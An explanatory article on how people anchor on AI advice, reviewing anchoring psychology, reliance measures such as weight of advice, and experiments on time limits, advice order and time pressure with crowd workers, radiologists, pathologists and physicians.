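# How people anchor on AI advice when they make decisions with it

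## What it means to anchor on AI advice

Anchoring on AI advice is the tendency to settle on a decision close to an AI system's answer, even when the AI is wrong and the person knew enough to do better. People now make many decisions with such an answer in front of them. Doctors read scans alongside a model's prediction, judges see a computed risk score before they pass sentence, and banks use models to manage credit risk. A person usually still makes the final decision, and anchoring matters most where an institution relies on that person to catch the AI's mistakes.

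Anchoring is an idea from psychology. In its best-known demonstration, reported in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to get a number between 0 and 100. They asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then asked participants to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25 percent in the group that got 10 and 45 percent in the group that got 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

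People can also supply the starting number themselves. In the same paper, high school students had five seconds to estimate either 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 or the same product written in ascending order. Multiplying the first few numbers from the left gives a much larger result in descending order than in ascending order. The median estimate was 2,250 for the descending order and 512 for the ascending order. Both groups stopped far short of the correct answer, 40,320.

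An anchor is a value that someone sees or thinks of early and that their later estimates stay close to. Adjustment is the movement away from the anchor as the person considers other evidence, and anchoring bias means adjusting less than that evidence warrants. When people decide with AI, the anchor is usually the AI's answer.

### Why adjustment stops early

Epley and Gilovich (2006), in *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, found that people stop adjusting once they reach a plausible value, unless they are able and willing to search for a better one. Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson (2010) describe a loop in which people test whether their current estimate is good enough, move it further from the anchor if it is not, and test again. For example, someone guessing the boiling point of water on Mount Everest might start at 100°C, knowing that thin air lowers it. If they find anything between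 65°C and 85°C plausible, they adjust down to 85°C and stop. On this account, the estimate is biased because people stop at the edge of the plausible range nearest the anchor, and the bias grows with the width of the range.

Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017), in *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, agree that people stop early but doubt that this is a failing. In their model, a person considers a series of small changes to their current estimate. The more probable the new value is relative to the current one, the more likely they are to accept the change. After enough steps the starting point no longer matters, but each step takes time. The best number of steps is therefore the one that minimises the total expected penalty for time spent and remaining error. That number is very small, which leaves the estimate biased toward the anchor. The person in this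 model decides beforehand how many steps the problem is worth, rather than stopping when they reach a plausible value.

The same researchers tested the trade-off in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment* (2018). Participants predicted when a commuter's bus would leave, and in some rounds they lost points for every second they took or for every minute they were off. People moved 50.7 percent of the way from their own starting guess to the correct value when there was no time penalty, and 31.0 percent when there was one. When the experimenters supplied the starting value, the drop was smaller, from 37.2 to 28.2 percent.

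Both accounts imply that people with more time will adjust more, and Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, designed their experiments on AI-assisted decisions around that prediction. But AI advice is an external anchor, and psychologists have disagreed about whether people adjust from such anchors at all. Epley and Gilovich argued in *Are adjustments insufficient?* (2004) that people adjust from a number they came up with themselves and know to be close but wrong, whereas an uncertain number from someone else influences them through a process other than adjustment. The leading explanation for that process was selective accessibility, in which asking yourself whether the anchor could be right brings to mind facts that fit it. If this explanation is correct, giving people more time may not reduce the anchor's influence.

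Simmons and colleagues replied in *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation on Anchoring and Adjustment* that people do adjust from supplied anchors, but that the adjustment is hard to detect when they are unsure whether to adjust up or down. In their experiments, rewards for accuracy increased adjustment when people knew which way to adjust. The bus experiment with supplied anchors supports their claim.

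Ordinary anchoring tasks have given less support to the prediction about time. In *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025) ran four preregistered studies with 898 people and found no effect of time on anchoring. In one, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after a hint that the true length was above or below a given number, which was half or double the true length. The hints shifted estimates by about 1,570 kilometres on average, and the shift was not significantly larger for people with a two-minute limit. Those people answered faster, in a median of 124 seconds against 266, but did not report feeling more hurried, so the time pressure may have been too mild to have an effect.

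Mental load should cut adjustment short much as a deadline does, but the evidence conflicts. In *Need for Cognition, Cognitive Load, and Forewarning do not Moderate Anchoring Effects*, Röseler, Bögler and colleagues (2024) found no effect of load on anchoring in replications with 657 people. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered study with 1,968 participants, found that load does strengthen anchoring. It seems safest to test the benefit of extra time task by task.

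### Advice that carries information

A number from a wheel of fortune has no bearing on the membership of the United Nations, so any influence it has on an estimate is a mistake, whereas AI advice is usually relevant to the question. Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, uses this difference to argue against calling it a "bias" to follow AI advice. Someone with good grounds to think that a model is right 85 percent of the time should stay close to its answers. Using that information is not a bias, even though it will sometimes lead them into error.

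Even in the laboratory, some anchors are more informative than the number from the wheel. Lieder and colleagues suggest that people may take a supplied number as a hint, as they would in conversation, where someone who mentions a figure normally has a reason to. The metastudy also found weaker anchoring when the anchor was less diagnostic, meaning that it gave less of a clue to the answer. So people seem to discount poor anchors, though the wheel experiment suggests they don't discount them enough. AI advice should rarely be ignored completely, so a researcher who wants to call someone's adjustment insufficient has to work out how much would have been sufficient.

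### Measures of reliance

The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of cases in which the person's final answer matches the AI's. It can be used whether people see the AI's answer from the start (advice-first) or record their own answer before seeing the AI's (answer-first). Rastogi and colleagues use it to measure anchoring, but only when the person has some reason to answer differently.

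The agreement rate is a weak measure of influence because two parties who are both often right will often agree. If a person and an AI each get 70 percent of yes-or-no questions right, and their errors are independent, they will agree on 58 percent of the questions (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) even if the AI has no influence on the person. Disagreement is also hard to interpret because, as Collins points out, it could come from either people who adjust away from an anchor or people who simply defer to the AI unless they see a clear reason not to.

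A recorded first answer helps. For questions with a right answer, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, use a scheme from Schemmer and colleagues that sorts the cases in which the first answer and the advice differ:

| First answer | AI advice | What the person does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Keeps their answer | Correct self-reliance |
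| Right | Wrong | Switches to the advice | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Switches to the advice | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps their answer | Under-reliance |

Relative self-reliance is how often a person keeps a correct first answer when the AI's advice is wrong. Relative AI-reliance is how often a person switches from a wrong first answer when the advice is right. Both are ratios, so someone who always knew which answer to believe would score 1 on each.

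The scheme excludes cases in which the person's first answer matches the advice, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI. This also excludes every mistake that the person and the AI share. The ratios also rely on hindsight. If an AI is right on 90 percent of yes-or-no questions and a person is right on 70 percent, with independent errors, they will disagree on 34 questions in a hundred, and the AI will be right on 27 of those. If the person can't tell which of them is wrong in any single case, their best policy is to switch to the AI's answer every time, but this gives them a relative self-reliance of zero.

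For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that they adopted it. Someone who first says 40, sees advice of 60 and settles on 50 has moved 10 of the 20 points toward the advice, which is a weight of 0.5. The weight is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, and when the two are close, a small change in the final answer can change it greatly. The measure also requires people to give an estimate before they see the advice. That first estimate can act as an anchor, so a low weight may be a sign that the person anchored on their own number rather than the AI's.

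Is 0.5 too much or too little? That depends on how accurate each party is. Suppose that the errors of the person and the AI are unbiased, so that each set averages out to zero, and that they are independent. Write σ for the standard deviation of each party's errors, roughly the size of a typical miss. If the person gives the advice a weight of w, the variance of the error in the final estimate is

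(1 − w)² × σ²(person) + w² × σ²(AI)

and the weight that makes this as small as possible is

best w = σ²(person) / (σ²(person) + σ²(AI))

If the person's errors have a standard deviation of 20 and the AI's have a standard deviation of 10, the best weight on the AI's advice is 400/(400 + 100) = 0.8. The person should then have moved from 40 to 56, so by stopping at 50 they used the advice too little. Averaging the two estimates gives errors with a standard deviation of about 11.2, which is worse than the 10 from copying the AI, while the best weight lowers it to 8.9. If the two error sizes are reversed, the best weight is 0.2 and the best answer is 44, so the same move to 50 is too large.

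The best weight depends heavily on the assumption that the person's errors and the AI's are independent. People and models often draw on the same evidence and may err in the same direction. If the errors in the first case had a correlation of 0.5, the best weight on the AI's estimate would rise from 0.8 to 1, because the person's estimate would no longer add anything useful.

### Anchoring bias, automation bias and justified trust

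A person who ends up near the AI's answer may have started there and stopped adjusting too soon. This is called anchoring bias, and it can happen whether or not the advice comes from a machine. Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's output over other evidence. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies, links automation bias to the belief that the system is superior. Automation bias can occur even when the advice comes last. Researchers often measure it by counting the correct answers that people abandon after wrong AI advice, as in the over-reliance row of the table. A person with justified trust stays close to the AI's answer because its record on that kind of case warrants it.

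Trust is also different from reliance. Raees and Papangelis treat trust as an attitude and reliance as observable behaviour, and a person may distrust a system but still have to use it. They call reliance appropriate only when people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. High agreement with an accurate system doesn't show that people can do this, since people who accept all of its advice will agree with it too.

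Researchers do not always distinguish anchoring bias from automation bias. Rastogi and colleagues note that earlier work studied anchoring on AI as a part of automation bias. They separate anchoring from badly calibrated trust, arguing that it has a different mechanism and different remedies. More time or a later look at the advice might help people who have not finished adjusting away from it, while people who trust the machine too much need to learn where it fails.

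Experimenters can rarely tell from final answers alone whether people are anchoring, showing automation bias, or trusting the AI with good reason, so they have to change the conditions and see how people respond. To help test for anchoring, they can vary when people see the advice or how long they have to decide. To help test for automation bias, they can give people identical advice, labeled as coming from a human or from a machine. If trust is justified, people should rely on the AI more when it is more accurate and less when it is less accurate, once they have had a fair chance to learn how accurate it is.

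## The 2022 experiments on giving people more time

Rastogi and colleagues wanted to know whether people move further from an AI's wrong answers when they have longer to decide. They built a mathematical model of a person deciding with AI advice and ran an experiment on time limits. They then derived a rule for dividing limited time among many cases and tested it in a second experiment.

### A model of anchoring on the AI's answer

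The model starts from Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating beliefs on new evidence. Suppose someone has to decide whether a student will pass or fail a class. For each answer, a rational person multiplies three things: how probable the answer seemed beforehand (the prior), and how probable the facts of the case and the AI's output would each be if that answer were true. They then choose the answer with the larger product. The model assumes that people treat the facts and the AI's output as separate pieces of evidence, though the AI may have used the same facts.

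To allow for bias, Rastogi and colleagues raise each of the three terms to a power:

P(answer | facts, AI output) ∝ P(facts | answer)^α × P(AI output | answer)^β × P(answer)^γ

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". When all three exponents are 1, this is ordinary Bayesian updating. An exponent above 1 gives evidence too much weight, and one between 0 and 1 gives it too little. For example, if the AI's output favours "pass" by 3 to 1, a β of 2 turns that into 9 to 1, and a β of 0.5 into about 1.7 to 1. A β above 1 represents anchoring on the AI, and a γ above 1 represents confirmation bias, the tendency to hold on to what one already believed. Only the relative size of the exponents affects which answer a person picks, since doubling all three leaves the same answer ahead.

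The exponents come from *A Biased Bayesian Inference for Decision-Making and Cognitive Control* (Matsumori, Koike and Matsumoto, 2018), in which a person anchors when the prior outweighs the new evidence. Rastogi and colleagues instead treat the AI's answer as a piece of evidence that the person overweights.

As β rises, the person agrees with the AI more often, until they always do. The researchers therefore used the agreement rate to measure anchoring. But the formula has no term for time, and neither experiment estimated β. The prediction about time comes instead from the accounts of why people stop adjusting early.

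### The first experiment

In the first experiment, 47 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, predicted whether students would pass or fail. They saw ten facts about each student, such as the parents' education, the number of absences and any past failures. The AI, a simple statistical model called a logistic regression, used the same ten facts. The workers first practised on 15 cases, and after each answer they saw the correct result and the AI's prediction.

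To induce anchoring, the researchers told participants that the AI was 85 percent accurate and chose practice cases consistent with that figure. Its accuracy on the full set of test data was only 66.5 percent. Participants then judged 36 new cases with the AI's answer in view from the start. The researchers flipped the AI's answer in eight cases where it had been right with moderate confidence, to give participants good reason to disagree. They flipped only a few because too many obvious errors might have destroyed trust in the AI. After the flips, the answers shown were right in 21 of the 36 cases, or 58.3 percent.

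Each participant did four blocks of nine cases, with two flipped cases in each block. They had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per case, depending on the block, and could not move on early. The researchers randomised the order of the time limits for each person.

Participants disagreed with the flipped answers 48 percent of the time when they had 10 seconds, and 67 percent of the time when they had 25. A straight line fitted to the results rises by 1 percentage point per second, or 15 points over the whole range. In the other 28 cases, disagreement stayed near 10 percent at every time limit, so extra time made people disagree more only where they had reason to.

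The evidence is thin, however. The 95 percent confidence interval for the slope runs from 0.001 to 0.018, so the true rise over those 15 seconds could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 27 percentage points. Each block had two flipped cases, so the result for each time limit is based on 94 answers. Collins objects that the researchers report only this one statistical test, don't explain why they chose it, and didn't preregister their analysis or publish their data. He also suspects an error in the chart, because 10 percent disagreement on the unflipped cases seems implausibly low.

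The experiment also had no group that worked without the AI under the same time limits. People with 25 seconds may have had time to read more of the ten facts than people with 10 seconds, and so reached better answers of their own. That would have raised disagreement with the flipped answers even if nobody was anchored.

### Dividing a fixed amount of time

Many organisations can't give people much extra time, even if it would help. Rastogi and colleagues give the example of a multinational company whose software checks tens of thousands of invoices a day for fraud. Even if the software flags only a small fraction, the experts who review those invoices may not keep up. Extra time can also do harm if it leads a person to move away from a correct answer.

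To find out where time is worth spending, the researchers split the accuracy of the person's final answers into two parts:

accuracy = P(agree | AI right) × P(AI right) + [1 − P(agree | AI wrong)] × P(AI wrong)

The first part covers cases in which the person accepts a correct answer, and the second covers cases in which they reject a wrong one. (The paper's next equation, which makes agreement depend on time, appears to drop the "1 −". The appendix uses the probability of disagreement, as it should, so the slip doesn't affect the argument.)

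Now suppose that a few more seconds reduce agreement with right answers by r points and agreement with wrong answers by w points. Accuracy then changes by

w × P(AI wrong) − r × P(AI right)

which is positive only if w/r is greater than P(AI right)/P(AI wrong). If the AI is right half the time, the extra seconds help as long as they reduce agreement with wrong answers more than agreement with right ones. If it is right 70 percent of the time, they have to reduce agreement with wrong answers more than 2.3 times as much. Time is therefore worth most where the AI is most likely to be wrong.

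Nobody knows in advance which answers are wrong, so the researchers use AI confidence as a guide and divide cases into low and high confidence. Their Assumption 1 has two halves:

- When AI confidence is low, more time never lowers the accuracy of the final answer.
- When AI confidence is high, more time never raises it.

Under Proposition 1, the best policy is to give every high-confidence case the minimum allowable time and let the low-confidence cases share the rest. The proof is that, under the assumption, moving a second from a high-confidence case to a low-confidence one can't reduce accuracy in either, so one should keep moving seconds until the high-confidence cases reach the minimum.

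In the second experiment, half the cases were low-confidence and the average time was 17.5 seconds. If the high-confidence cases get the minimum of 10 seconds, the low-confidence cases get 25, because (10 + 25)/2 = 17.5. Compared with giving every case 17.5 seconds, this shifts 7.5 seconds from each high-confidence case to a low-confidence one, since extra time is supposed to help only in the low-confidence cases.

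The assumption is plausible if the AI's confidence tracks its accuracy and if people are better than the AI on low-confidence cases and worse on high-confidence ones. But a badly calibrated model could be highly confident and wrong, and the rule would then give people the least time on the errors they most need to catch. The researchers therefore recommend keeping the minimum time above zero.

### The second experiment

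The second experiment used the same task with 479 new workers, but the researchers trained the AI without three of the ten facts: weekly study hours, time spent out with friends, and enrolment in extra educational support. Participants could still see all ten, so they had information that the AI lacked. They again heard that the AI was 85 percent accurate, but it was right in 60 percent of the 40 test cases.

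The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five groups. One group worked without the AI. The other four saw its answers and had the same average time per case. In one of these four groups, participants also saw whether the AI's confidence in each case was "low" or "high", which gave them a reason for the changing time limits.

| Group | Seconds per case | Accuracy, all cases | Accuracy where the AI was wrong with low confidence |
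|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 25 | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| Constant time | 17.5 | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| Random time | 10 or 25, at random | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| Confidence-based time | 25 if low, 10 if high | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| Confidence-based time with label | 25 if low, 10 if high | 61.9% | 43.8% |

Overall accuracy was almost the same in every group, and no AI-assisted group beat people working alone. The assisted groups could have done much better. People alone were right in about half of the cases the AI got wrong, so someone who always knew whether to take their own answer or the AI's would have scored about 80 percent.

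The groups differed most when the AI was wrong and its confidence was low. Seeing the AI's wrong answer cut accuracy from 61.8 percent, the rate for people working alone, to between 36 and 44 percent. Different time limits can't explain this drop, because people working alone and people on the confidence-based schedule both had 25 seconds for these cases. The label raised accuracy from 37.5 to 43.8 percent, about a quarter of the way to the rate for people working alone.

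Those cases made up only about 10 of the 40, because the AI was right in 70 percent of high-confidence cases and so in about half of the low-confidence ones. The label group's gain on them over constant time would alone have raised overall accuracy by nearly 2 points. Its overall lead was only 0.4 points and was not statistically significant, so it must have lost most of that gain on other cases. Collins sees the same pattern across the groups: whenever people followed fewer wrong answers, they also followed fewer right ones.

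#### The time limits and the label

Without the label, the longer time limit made little difference to accuracy. For low-confidence wrong answers, accuracy was 37.5 percent with 25 seconds and 36.4 percent with 17.5 seconds. If the slope from the first experiment had held, the difference would have been about 7.5 percentage points. The flipped cases in the first experiment may have been unusually easy to catch, because the researchers chose cases where the facts had led the AI to the right answer.

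The researchers acknowledge that they can't isolate the label's effect. Everyone who saw the label also had the confidence-based schedule, so the label might have worked just as well with 17.5 seconds for every case, or only because people had extra time to act on it. Distinguishing these possibilities would have required another group that saw the label and had the same amount of time for every case.

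A later experiment gives some evidence that information about confidence matters in itself. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people who saw the AI's predicted probability recovered from 37.5 percent of its wrong answers, while people who saw explanations written by a language model recovered from 16.2 percent. The first group also agreed with fewer of the AI's right answers, 75.8 percent against 84.2 percent, and overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

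In the high-confidence cases, the researchers expected people with only 10 seconds to stay close to the AI, which would have helped because the AI was usually right. But people in the confidence-based group without the label agreed with the AI 84 percent of the time, compared with about 88 percent in the constant-time and random-time groups. The researchers suggest that people came to distrust the AI because they had a long time to consider only its weakest answers. The label seemed to reduce the problem.

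If that is right, the allocation rule leaves out the effect that time spent on one case has on how people handle the next. The researchers conclude that future models should allow for changes in people's opinion of the AI as they work. The first experiment also gave little reason to expect shorter time limits to raise agreement in ordinary cases, since agreement on the unflipped answers hardly varied with the time limit.

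### Was it bias?

Participants in both experiments followed wrong answers from the AI that they could have rejected. Whether this was a bias depends on what they had reason to believe. Collins points out that the researchers had told participants the AI was 85 percent accurate and shown them practice cases that confirmed it. He would treat the AI's answer as a prior and base its strength on that stated accuracy.

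The researchers' own model can express this objection. A person's belief about the AI's accuracy belongs in the term P(AI output | answer), while β describes how far they overweight the AI given that belief. Suppose that the facts favour the opposite answer to the AI's by 3 to 1, that both answers seemed equally likely beforehand, and that the AI is equally accurate for passes and fails. With α at 1, the odds in favour of the AI's answer are

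(accuracy / (1 − accuracy))^β / 3

and the person agrees with the AI if this is greater than 1.

| Believed accuracy of the AI | Odds that the AI is right, before seeing the facts | Odds for its answer at β = 1 | β needed to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% (what participants heard) | 5.7 | 1.9 | above 0.6 |
| 66.5% (all test data, first experiment) | 2.0 | 0.7 | above 1.6 |
| 58.3% (answers shown, first experiment) | 1.4 | 0.5 | above 3.3 |

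Someone who believes the 85 percent figure would be right to agree with the AI at β = 1, and would agree even if they gave the AI somewhat too little weight. Someone who knows that the figure is 58.3 percent would agree only if they were badly anchored. The agreement rate therefore can't distinguish people who believe the 85 percent figure from people who know the real one but are badly anchored.

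The effect of time is ambiguous in the same way. Suppose a person who believes the 85 percent figure finds evidence of 3 to 1 against the AI in 10 seconds and, after reading more of the facts, 6 to 1 in 25 seconds. At β = 1, they should agree with the AI in the first case and disagree in the second, because the 85 percent figure implies odds of about 5.7 to 1 in the AI's favor. Disagreement would rise with time, as it did in the first experiment, even though the person was never biased.

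The label could also have worked by changing how reliable people believed the AI's answer to be. The AI was right in about half of its low-confidence cases, little better than chance, so a person who learns that its confidence is low should give its answer less weight. This would raise accuracy without any change in β.

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, offer a general test for disputes like this one. Researchers can attribute a loss to bias only if their experiment gives participants enough information for a perfectly rational person to find the best decision. Of 39 studies that drew conclusions about flaws in human decisions with AI, only 10 met this standard in at least one condition. Some studies gave participants enough information in principle, but the information was inaccurate, most often because the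 stated accuracy differed from the accuracy participants then experienced. The sample covered papers published up to 2021, so it left out "Deciding Fast and Slow", which has the same problem. A rational person who trusted its instructions would also have followed too many wrong answers.

Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, found that a model's stated accuracy and the accuracy people observed each generally influenced their willingness to follow it more than its confidence did. The 85 percent claim therefore probably accounts for some of the agreement that Rastogi and colleagues attribute to anchoring, though the published results aren't enough to determine how much.

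The researchers defend the claim as realistic. A model's accuracy can fall on data unlike its training data, which is known as distribution shift, and people may keep trusting it as much as before. This does happen, and knowing how people cope with it is useful. But the defence fits the first experiment poorly, because most of the AI's shortfall there came from flipping eight correct answers. Without the flips, the AI would have been right in 29 of the 36 cases, or 81 percent, which is close to what participants had heard. The defence fits the second experiment better, because the AI there made its own mistakes, although the researchers had weakened it on purpose.

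Collins (2026) replies in *The AI behind the curtain* that distribution shift only makes the results harder to interpret, because the experimenters had deliberately created the conditions for justified trust. People whose trust rests on an outdated accuracy figure may need a correct figure more than extra time. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), an experiment on lie detection, supports this. People who knew how accurate their AI adviser was gained from its advice overall and avoided losses from some advisers by relying on them less. Those who did not know made no significant gain.

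## Showing the advice later, and working under time pressure

An organisation that can't give people more time can still have them record their own answer before they see the AI's. This doesn't remove anchoring, because people then start from their own answer instead. Suppose someone finds any estimate between 45 and 55 plausible, and the AI's estimate is 60. If they start from 60 and adjust until the number seems plausible, they stop at 55. If they have already written down 45, they have little reason to change it. Writing down 45 first makes their final estimate more accurate if the truth is 40, and less accurate if it is 60.

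Working alone first might also lead people to study the evidence more closely. If answering first only makes people anchor on their own answer instead of the AI's, we would expect them to reject more of the AI's answers, right or wrong. If it also improves their judgement, we would expect them to reject mainly the wrong ones.

### Radiologists who answer first

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested the timing of AI advice with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist looked at 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present. The AI gave a probability for every finding and marked those at 60 percent or above with a red triangle. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's advice from the start, and eight saw it only after recording provisional diagnoses. The researchers counted as correct the majority view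 of 10 to 13 radiologists who had labelled each image earlier.

When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw its advice first reported the finding in 71 percent of cases, and those who gave their own answer first reported it in 65 percent. The p-value for this difference was 0.07, below the researchers' threshold of 0.1 but above the more usual 0.05. The two groups hardly differed on findings the AI did not flag.

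A finding at 59 percent is almost the same as one at 60 percent, but only the second gets a triangle, so a sudden jump in diagnoses at the 60 percent threshold is probably due to the triangle. The estimated jump was 0.24 in the advice-first group and 0.11 in the answer-first group, a clearly significant difference. Advice-first radiologists reported 20 percent of findings just below the threshold and 48 percent just above it, compared with 25 and 40 percent for answer-first radiologists.

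Even the 0.11 jump may overstate the triangles' effect on the answer-first group. After seeing the AI's answers, these radiologists changed only 70 of their 10,560 diagnoses, or about 5 percent of those that conflicted with the AI. In 47 of the 70, they added a flagged finding they had left out. These additions made up about 4 percent of the flagged findings they judged, so part of the jump probably comes from real differences between findings on either side of the threshold.

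The change of order had opposite effects on right and wrong advice. On the findings with the most reliable labels, accuracy was:

| | Advice-first | Answer-first |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong | 62% | 66% |
| AI right | 96% | 94% |

A change of anchor would produce these differences. However, the researchers report no significance test for them, and the standard errors on wrong advice are 2 and 4 points, so the gap on wrong advice could easily be chance. Across all findings, the AI alone was 94 percent accurate, the advice-first group 91 percent and the answer-first group 90 percent.

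The researchers had expected answer-first work to take longer, but both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image. Individual speeds varied widely, so the small sample could have hidden a real difference. Answer-first radiologists often spent little time on the AI's output once they saw it. They called it useful for 17 percent of images, compared with 36 percent in the advice-first group. When they reported a finding that the AI had not flagged, they wanted a colleague's opinion in 6 percent of cases, compared with 11 percent in the advice-first group. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that late advice is easier to disregard because reopening a finished case takes effort.

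### Other ways to make people think first

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three "cognitive forcing functions", designs meant to make people reason before they accept advice. In the first, people gave their own answer before seeing the AI's suggestion. In the second, they had to click a button to see it. In the third, they waited 30 seconds for it and saw a message saying that the AI was processing the image. The researchers compared these with two ordinary designs that showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

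For each picture of a meal, the 199 participants chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and picked a replacement with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour. The simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75 percent of meals. In the rest, it overlooked that ingredient and suggested replacing another one.

| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
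| Right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Participants in the forcing designs caught far more of the AI's errors, though still many fewer than people who never saw its advice. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, which implies that their accuracy fell from about 72 to 67 percent on the three quarters of meals where the AI was right. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, and the published figures combine them, so there is no separate estimate for people who answered before seeing the advice.

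People who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, benefited more. The researchers split participants at the median on this trait, and both halves found the right ingredient more often when the advice was wrong. The rate rose from 8 to 29 percent in the high group and from 9 to 26 percent in the low group. The share who also chose the best replacement rose from 2 to 11 percent in the high group. It rose from 3 to 6 percent in the low group, but that gain was not significant.

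When the AI was wrong, participants did best with the designs they trusted and preferred least. A company that chooses its interface by user satisfaction could therefore pick the one with which users catch the fewest of the AI's errors.

### Time pressure

If time pressure makes people stop adjusting early, they should stay closer to the AI's answer when they see it first, and closer to their own when they answer first. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2024) tested both orders with logic puzzles in which participants used a list of rules to choose medicines for sick aliens. The AI recommended the best medicine in 60 percent of puzzles, an acceptable but inferior one in 20 percent, and a wrong one in 20 percent. Over-reliance was the share of inferior and wrong recommendations that people adopted. To create time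 pressure, the researchers showed a 60-second countdown for each puzzle, though people could continue after it ran out.

In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between blocks with and without timers. When the advice came first, over-reliance was 51 percent without a timer and 56 percent with one, not a significant difference. But people who had worked under a timer tended to keep working quickly after it was gone, so the blocks without a timer were no longer a reliable comparison.

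The second experiment avoided this problem by giving each of 316 people only one condition.

| | Over-reliance, no timer | Over-reliance, timer | Seconds per puzzle, no timer | Seconds per puzzle, timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice-first | 41% | 59% | 76 | 41 |
| Answer-first | 36% | 44% | 79 | 55 |

Time pressure raised over-reliance by 18 points in the advice-first group, a significant increase, and by 8 points in the answer-first group, which the researchers call marginal. The order of work made a significant difference to over-reliance only under time pressure. Even then, accuracy differed little, at 74 percent in the advice-first group and 76 percent in the answer-first group. The answer-first group also took 14 seconds longer per puzzle.

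Some people may benefit more than average from answering before they see the advice. In an exploratory analysis, Swaroop and colleagues looked at the half of participants who followed bad advice most often. On hard puzzles under time pressure, these people were right 55 percent of the time when the advice came first and 70 percent when they answered first. The other half were about equally accurate either way. People's over-reliance in the first half of a session predicted their over-reliance in the second, so a system could in principle learn who over-relies on advice and have them answer first.

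Time pressure can also make people rely on the AI less. Swaroop and colleagues describe an earlier study by Cao and colleagues in which people always answered before seeing the AI's advice. Giving them less time to revise that answer usually reduced their reliance on the AI, as one would expect if they were anchored on their own answer. Cutting the time before the first answer had no consistent effect.

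#### Pathologists with ten seconds

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) studied time pressure with 28 pathology experts, most of whom had more than 15 years of experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, while seeing an AI's estimate. In each round they judged half the images under a 10-second countdown.

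The mean weight of advice was 0.51, which would usually mean that people moved about halfway to the AI's estimate. But the researchers used a version of the measure that ignores direction. If someone first said 40, saw advice of 60 and then said 30, the ordinary weight would be −0.5 because they moved away from the advice, but this version would give 0.25. Experts who simply gave a different estimate two weeks later would therefore seem to have used the advice.

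A regression that accounts for direction gave a similar result, with a coefficient of 0.55 on the expert's first estimate and 0.44 on the AI's. This doesn't fully solve the problem either, because a second look at an image can bring an expert closer to the truth, and so closer to an accurate AI, even without its advice. The study would have needed a group that made both estimates without AI advice to separate the effect of the advice from that of a second look.

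With the countdown, the weight rose from 0.48 to 0.54 and the regression coefficient on the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48. The experts' average error still fell with the AI, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without a time limit and from 15.3 to 12.2 points with one.

The results look less favourable near a threshold that matters in practice. Direct DNA sequencing needs a sample with at least 25 percent tumour cells, so the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of that line. In 38 of 560 assessments (about 7 percent), an expert who had been correct without the AI followed its advice and ended up on the wrong side. In 29, an expert who had been wrong followed the advice and ended up on the right side. Experts overturned 19 correct answers with the countdown and 19 without it, but their final estimates in those cases were off by an average of 27.8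 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it.

### Order, time and incentives with language models

A language model can explain its answer and respond to objections, which might make late advice harder to ignore. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested both orders with 70 American physicians and a customised version of GPT-4. The physicians diagnosed up to six written cases and recommended next steps. The 27 in the advice-first group could see the model's analysis before writing their own, while the 43 in the answer-first group worked alone first. The system could then list where the physician and the model agreed and disagreed, and criticise each diagnosis.

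Physicians in the answer-first group scored 75 percent before they saw the model's analysis and 82 percent after. The advice-first group scored 85 percent, which was not significantly different from the answer-first group's final score. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the advice-first group scored 8.9 points higher (95 percent confidence interval 1.1 to 16). The model alone averaged 87 percent, so this result is expected if earlier advice has more influence.

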